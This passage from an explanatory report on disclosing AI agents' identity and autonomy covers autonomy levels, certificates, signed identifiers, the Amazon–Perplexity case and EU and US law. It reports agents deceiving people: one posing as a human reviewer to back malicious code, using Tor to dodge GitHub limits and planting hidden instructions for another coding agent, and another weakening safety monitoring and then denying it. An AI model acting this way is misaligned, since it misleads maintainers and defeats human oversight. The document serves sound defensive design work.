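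Demir told Reuters (2026), "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me." The two accounts made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot about it and stood by his warning. The program's maintainer rejected the change.

A second opinion should carry weight only if it is independent. Suppose Demir was 90 per cent sure that the code was malicious, which is odds of 9 to 1, and that a genuine reviewer who is right nine times in ten then called it clean. Such a reviewer is nine times as likely to call clean code clean as to call malicious code clean, so the odds should fall to evens:

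9 × (0.1 / 0.9) = 1

He would be right to lower his estimate from 90 to 50 per cent. But the agent would have called the code clean whatever was in it, so "Lena Brandt" should not have changed his mind at all. The discussion did not show him which case he was in.

Labelling both accounts as AI would have removed the engineer's invented authority, but their reviews could still have looked separate. Demir needed to know that one agent was behind both, and the agent was very unlikely to disclose this while trying to deceive him. In replays of the exercise, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. An agent that answers one question honestly may therefore still label itself dishonestly.

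An agent may hide that it is automated, so the label should come from something it cannot edit, such as the company's mail server. Regulators drafting rules for marker lamps on cars take the opposite approach and want the car to control the lamp, because a driver might misuse it. A label the agent cannot edit would work for the bakery, but it would have exposed Lena Brandt only if GitHub had recognised the account as an agent's. That agent used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get round some of GitHub's restrictions.

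Labels on honest agents could even help a dishonest one, because if nearly every agent a maintainer meets is labelled, an unlabelled account will seem more likely to be human. Running the code was the check that worked, and it exposes malware whether a human or an AI wrote it. AISI admits that in several cases success or failure depended on human vigilance alone, and a volunteer with 50 submissions to read will find it hard to stay vigilant.

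Software may also read an agent's messages. According to SC Media, the agent wrote a post about another of the developer's programs and hid instructions in it for the developer's own AI coding agent. A footer written for people would not reliably protect an AI agent that reads the post.

### Keeping the disclosure with the message

The bakery should put its disclosure next to the number it concerns. People are more likely to copy "60 sacks (an AI agent chose this quantity, nobody has checked it)" into the mill's order system than to copy a disclosure in a footer. The email should open by identifying the sender as the bakery's AI purchasing agent, and give the owner's telephone number. It should not ask the mill to "please verify this order", because that shifts the work to the mill without explaining what might be wrong.

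The bakery can test this with the mill's agreement. It sends 20 labelled orders, with the disclosure in the footer of a randomly chosen half and beside the quantity in the rest. For each order, someone asks the worker who loads the lorry whether anybody at the bakery checked the quantity. The clerk who opened the email may well know, but the loader is the last person who can stop a wrong order from leaving.

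## Stating an agent's autonomy level in a form that can be checked

Most autonomy statements, which describe what an AI agent may do without a person, require readers to trust the company that wrote them, just as a loader who reads that nobody has checked a quantity has to trust the bakery. To write a statement that outsiders can check, a company has to decide what it should contain, who should vouch for it and how it should reach the people and computers that need it.

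### What to state, and who should vouch for it

No one involved knows everything that belongs in the statement, because the company that built the agent does not know what limits the bakery has set, and the bakery does not know how the agent behaves in every situation.

| What to state | Who can vouch for it | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is acting, and for whom | The agent's provider and its customer | Digital signatures |
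| The most the agent can do without asking | An independent tester | A certificate for that version |
| What the customer has allowed | The customer | A signed permission with an expiry date |
| What a person did about this action | Software that records approvals | An audit of the records |
| Who can still change it, and until when | The customer | A telephone call |

The agent is not listed in the middle column because its own statements are not enough evidence. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so. An honest agent can also be wrong. It may not know whether the owner read her copy of an email, and if somebody has hijacked it with hidden instructions, it may still describe itself as it did before.

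### Five roles for the user

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, each named after the user's role.

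| Level | User's role | How the work is divided | Control the agent must offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans, and the agent helps on request | The user starts or approves each action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do the work | Either can hand work to the other, and both can see progress |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences | A way to give detailed feedback |
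| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential | Approval requests, under conditions the user can set |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can read its logs | An emergency off switch |

Levels 3 and 4 are the easiest to confuse. In an example by Feng and colleagues, a user wants a report on the economic effects of AI. A Level 3 agent might ask what the report should achieve, while a Level 4 agent chooses a format and asks the user only to confirm it.

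The scale measures how far a developer has designed the agent to work without its user, regardless of how capable the agent is. A very capable agent that must ask before every action is at Level 1. Developers can therefore choose a level and build the controls for it.

The scale is less useful to outsiders, partly because Feng and colleagues count other AI agents as possible users, so the "approver" of a Level 4 agent could be another program. Someone at a mill who reads "Level 4: a user approves consequential actions" would naturally assume the user is a person, so a statement for outsiders has to specify whether the approver is a person.

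### An agent that changes level during a task

An agent's level can change several times within one task. Suppose the bakery's agent works out the weekly flour order on Monday. If it asks the owner how many sacks she expects to need, she is a consultant (Level 3). If the order costs more than £500, the agent needs her approval (Level 4). This week's 60 sacks cost £450, so the agent sends the order without asking for approval, and the owner is an observer, as at Level 5. But she can still change the order until Thursday, which a Level 5 user could not do.

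The agent's overall design is probably Level 4, because the owner has set the conditions under which it must ask. If the email carried that label, the mill could reasonably assume that she had approved an order 50 per cent larger than usual. The statement "Nobody had to approve this order" is accurate, and the mill can understand it without knowing the scale.

Commercial products vary just as much. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that ordinary chat may be at Level 1 while a research mode in the same product is between Levels 3 and 5. It places ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites for people, at Levels 2 to 4. HubSpot's business agents are at Levels 1 to 3 while a customer sets them up, and at Level 5 once events such as a database change can start them automatically.

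A company could avoid this problem by publishing only the highest level its product can reach, which would help buyers judge the worst case. But many products can reach Level 5 in some setting, so they would all carry the same label. Like an SAE level on a car's boot, the label would describe what the product can do, not its current control state, so the recipient of an email would learn nothing about that email.

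### Autonomy certificates

The highest level is still worth knowing if somebody independent has tested it. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates for this. A developer would give a third party a working copy of its agent and an "autonomy case" arguing, with evidence, that the agent never exceeds a certain level. The third party could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company. It would run its own private tests and, if the agent passed, issue a digital certificate that other developers and agents could read.

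The certificate would cover one combination of AI model, instructions, tools and working environment. If the developer changed any of these, it would have to renew the certificate, though Feng and colleagues expect small updates to go through faster. If a developer updated its agent every six weeks and renewal took four, the current version would have a valid certificate for only two weeks in every six.

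Certifying the software that enforces the agent's limits would reduce this problem. If the bakery's payment system blocks any order above £500 without the owner's approval, the limit holds whichever model runs the agent. The tester would need to re-examine the payment system only when it changed.

Customers can also change an agent's autonomy without altering the product. When the bakery owner clicked "don't ask again", her agent could then email every supplier without approval. A certificate that ignored this setting would have been wrong from then on. The certificate should therefore cover the most permissive setting available, or the software should withdraw it when a customer exceeds the certified level.

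The "assisted evaluation" that Feng and colleagues suggest also needs improvement. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is below a chosen threshold, a user gives it more help in each new round until it passes. The amount of help it needed determines its level, but an agent may seek more or less help than it needs.

For example, an agent might order a bakery's flour without ever asking anyone and choose the right quantity 60 per cent of the time. If the threshold is 90 per cent, it fails the first round and does not count as Level 5, even though it works entirely alone and is the kind of agent outsiders most need to be warned about.

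A better test would put the agent in situations where it should ask for approval and count how often it acts before asking. The tester should include orders just above the limit to see whether the agent splits them, for example by turning a £900 order into two of £450. Passing would not prove that the agent always asks, because even if it asked before all 300 orders that required approval, the true rate of unapproved orders could be as high as 1 per cent.

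### What the AI Agent Index found

Staufer and colleagues reviewed 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. For 21, they found no documented practice of even the simplest form of disclosure, which is telling people by default that the agent is AI. Companies that sell agent-building tools to businesses generally left disclosure to their customers.

Agents were also hard for websites to recognise. A program that visits a website sends it a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser or other software. Only seven of the 30 agents had published stable strings and internet addresses that a website could check. Six used strings resembling Google Chrome's, so their visits looked like a person's. One product, Browser Use, advertised that its agent browsed "like a human".

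These figures cover only what companies had published. Staufer and colleagues did not test how the agents behaved, so some of the 21 may disclose that they are AI even though their companies have not documented it. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies made substantive comments. The review predates the EU's disclosure rules, which took effect in August 2026. For a new edition, researchers could have each agent email a volunteer and fill in a form on a test website, then record what it discloses.

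The index also lists four agents that could run by themselves but had no documented way for a user to stop them. Unless they had an undocumented one, they lacked the only control that Feng and colleagues require at Level 5.

### Four ways to carry the statement

A company can state an agent's autonomy level in the message, on the agent's account, in a signed web request or in a record linked to an identifier.

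| Carrier | What it can convey | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the message | Anything a person can read, including who approved what | Anyone can type it, and people may drop it when they copy the message |
| Account label | That an agent uses the account | It is wrong whenever a person uses the same account |
| Signed web request | Which company's agent sent the request | People do not see it, and it does not show what the customer allowed |
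| Agent identifier | Which running agent acted, with links to its permissions and certificates | It needs a trusted register, and thieves can steal it |

An account label works best if the agent has its own account. If the bakery owner and her agent share an email address, a permanent "AI" label will be wrong on every email she writes herself, and suppliers will learn to ignore it.

ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the index that signed its web requests. OpenAI's software signs each request with a private key, and the website checks the signature against a public key that OpenAI has published. Another program can copy a user-agent string, but it cannot produce a valid signature without the private key.

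The signature proves that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not which customer sent the agent or what that customer allowed it to do. If one customer uses the agent to abuse a website, the site may have to block all of them. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a remedy called a hashed user ID, which turns an account name into a code that stays the same from visit to visit. A site can then act against one account without learning whose it is. A coalition whose members have not been named is also taking the issue of agent identity to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet.

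*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier, much as people can identify a particular Boeing 747 and look up facts about it. The identifier on a flour order would then identify the copy of the agent that placed the order. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that identifiers could include certifications, and an autonomy certificate could be one of these. Identifiers could also let someone stop one harmful agent without stopping every copy of the product.

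*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes attaching identifiers to selected outputs, such as purchases, and making them visible only to certain parties. Those outside the company that issued an identifier must also be able to interpret it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work only within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. "Agent 3" may be enough for the bakery's own records, but the mill needs an identifier it can look up.

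*Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users. A stolen identifier can do more harm than a missing one, because it gives the mill a reason to trust the thief's order. The bakery therefore needs a quick way to cancel an identifier, and the mill has to check for cancellations before it accepts an order.

### Amazon and Perplexity

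Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, includes an agent that can shop on Amazon for its users. According to Staufer and colleagues, Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity has argued that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch web pages for a user, so they need not follow the instructions that websites publish for automated crawlers.

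Amazon and Perplexity have been fighting in public since November 2025, according to Campbell (2026) in *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. A lower court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from making purchases on Amazon, but the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban on 4 August 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the agent had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking laws. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that, in the court's view, the user accesses the site through the agent, and Perplexity does not.

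The court also held that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). It left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Rijo concludes that no statute lets retailers bar shopping agents. That goes further than a court's ruling on a temporary ban, which did not decide whether such agents have to identify themselves. If other courts also treat the user as the visitor, knowing that an agent is called "Comet" will be of limited use to a shop. When a customer disputes a purchase, the shop needs to know whether that customer authorised it.

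A shop can also easily turn away an agent that identifies itself, so the agent's maker has a reason not to disclose it. Some agents act inside the customer's browser, where a shop may be unable to detect them. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a consultant's briefing for public services and businesses, therefore recommends safeguards that do not depend on detection, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer and a way to undo the action. These safeguards also protect people from their own mistakes.

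### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It has applied since 2 August 2026. The amendments approved that June, described in the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026), simplify parts of the Act but leave this date unchanged. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that only one duty had a grace period, which gave providers of older systems until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. That period has ended, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

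Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an agent should disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider cannot tell in advance whether the agent will deal with people, it should design the agent to disclose both whenever it is reasonably likely to encounter a person. The guidelines are not binding, and they go further than Article 50, which mentions only that people are interacting with AI. A provider could therefore dispute the duty to say whom the agent acts for, and only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question.

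For the bakery, the duty to disclose falls mainly on the company that supplies its agent. The statement "Supervised by our staff" would not remove this duty because, under the guidelines, the mere possibility of human review is not a reason to avoid disclosure. If the owner properly reviewed an AI-written order and sent it herself, no label would be necessary. The rules cover less once the order leaves the email, because short strings of numbers or letters do not need machine-readable marks and the duty to inform people does not apply to purely machine-to-machine messages. A loader could therefore end up working from an unmarked "60".

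State laws in the United States are narrower. California's Senate Bill 1001, passed in 2018, bans passing off a bot as human to deceive people about a message's content when the aim is to encourage a sale or influence a vote. An operator that clearly discloses the bot is not liable. An accurate but unlabelled flour order would probably be lawful, because the bakery does not intend to deceive the mill. Utah's law, as amended in 2025, requires businesses that use generative AI with consumers to disclose it when a consumer clearly asks. People in licensed occupations must disclose it without being asked in certain high-risk interactions. Utah's law would not normally cover a bakery ordering from a mill.

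All three laws cover identity, but none requires a company to disclose an agent's autonomy or confidence. The guidelines come closest to covering autonomy when they suggest that digital wallets could hold proof of an agent's identity and authorisations. An email could comply with all of these rules and still leave the mill unaware that nobody had approved the order. Lawmakers could start to close this gap by banning false claims of human approval, which an inspector can check against a company's records. A rule requiring companies to state an agent's autonomy level as a number would be harder to enforce, because one agent can operate at three levels in a week.

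### A sample disclosure for a purchasing agent

The bakery needs one version of the statement for the clerk at the mill and another for the mill's computer. The clerk's version could open the email:

> This order is from Hill Street Bakery's AI purchasing agent. Please send 60 sacks of flour instead of the usual 40. The agent chose this quantity without last week's sales figures, and nobody has checked it. Ann Hill, the owner, can change the order until 5 pm on Thursday. Her number is [telephone number].

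It leaves out the autonomy level, which few clerks would understand, and the £500 spending limit, which a dishonest supplier could use to set prices. It names the missing sales figures instead of giving a percentage, because the clerk can ask the owner about them. It says "AI purchasing agent" because the European Commission considers a generic word such as "assistant" too unclear.

The computer's version can be longer. In this example, each entry has a digital signature from whoever is in a position to know it.

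| Entry | Content | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Purchasing agent, running copy 4417 | Agent's provider |
| Acting for | Hill Street Bakery | Bakery |
| Permission | May order flour from this mill until 31 December | Bakery |
| Order | Number 212, 60 sacks, sent Monday at 09:14 | Agent's provider |
| Human approval | Not required and not given | Approval software |
| Changes | Owner can change the order until Thursday at 17:00 | Bakery |
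| Known gap | Last week's sales figures missing | Agent's provider |
| Track record | 170 of the last 200 similar orders needed no correction | Agent's provider |
| Highest level | Level 4, for this version only | Independent tester |

The approval software has to run outside the agent's control, or the agent could invent an approval. Loosemore recommends that a service check who sent the agent, then whether that person's permission covers this exact action, and finally whether the action is within the service's own limits. The mill's computer could do the same. If the mill telephoned about any order more than 25 per cent above the usual amount, it would query the order for 60 sacks even though every signature was valid, because valid signatures don't guarantee that the quantity is right. After accepting an order, the mill should send a receipt to the owner herself, so that she can spot an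 order she did not expect.

The bakery can test the clerk's version by running the comprehension test for external displays with people who handle orders. It can ask them who chose the quantity, whether anyone checked it and what they would do if it looked wrong. The dangerous misunderstanding would be to think that the owner had approved it.

The computer's version needs a technical test with deliberately bad records:

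1. Change 60 sacks to 600 after the provider has signed the order.
2. Send last week's valid record again.
3. Use a permission that the bakery has cancelled.
4. Claim that the owner approved the order, without the approval software's signature.
5. Change the agent's settings halfway through a task.

The mill's computer should reject the first four. In the fifth test, the next record should show the new setting.

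A validly signed statement can still be false, so the provider should also compare a random sample of the statements with its customers' approval records. When a record shows that the owner approved an order, it proves only that she clicked, so the provider should ask her soon afterwards what the quantity was.
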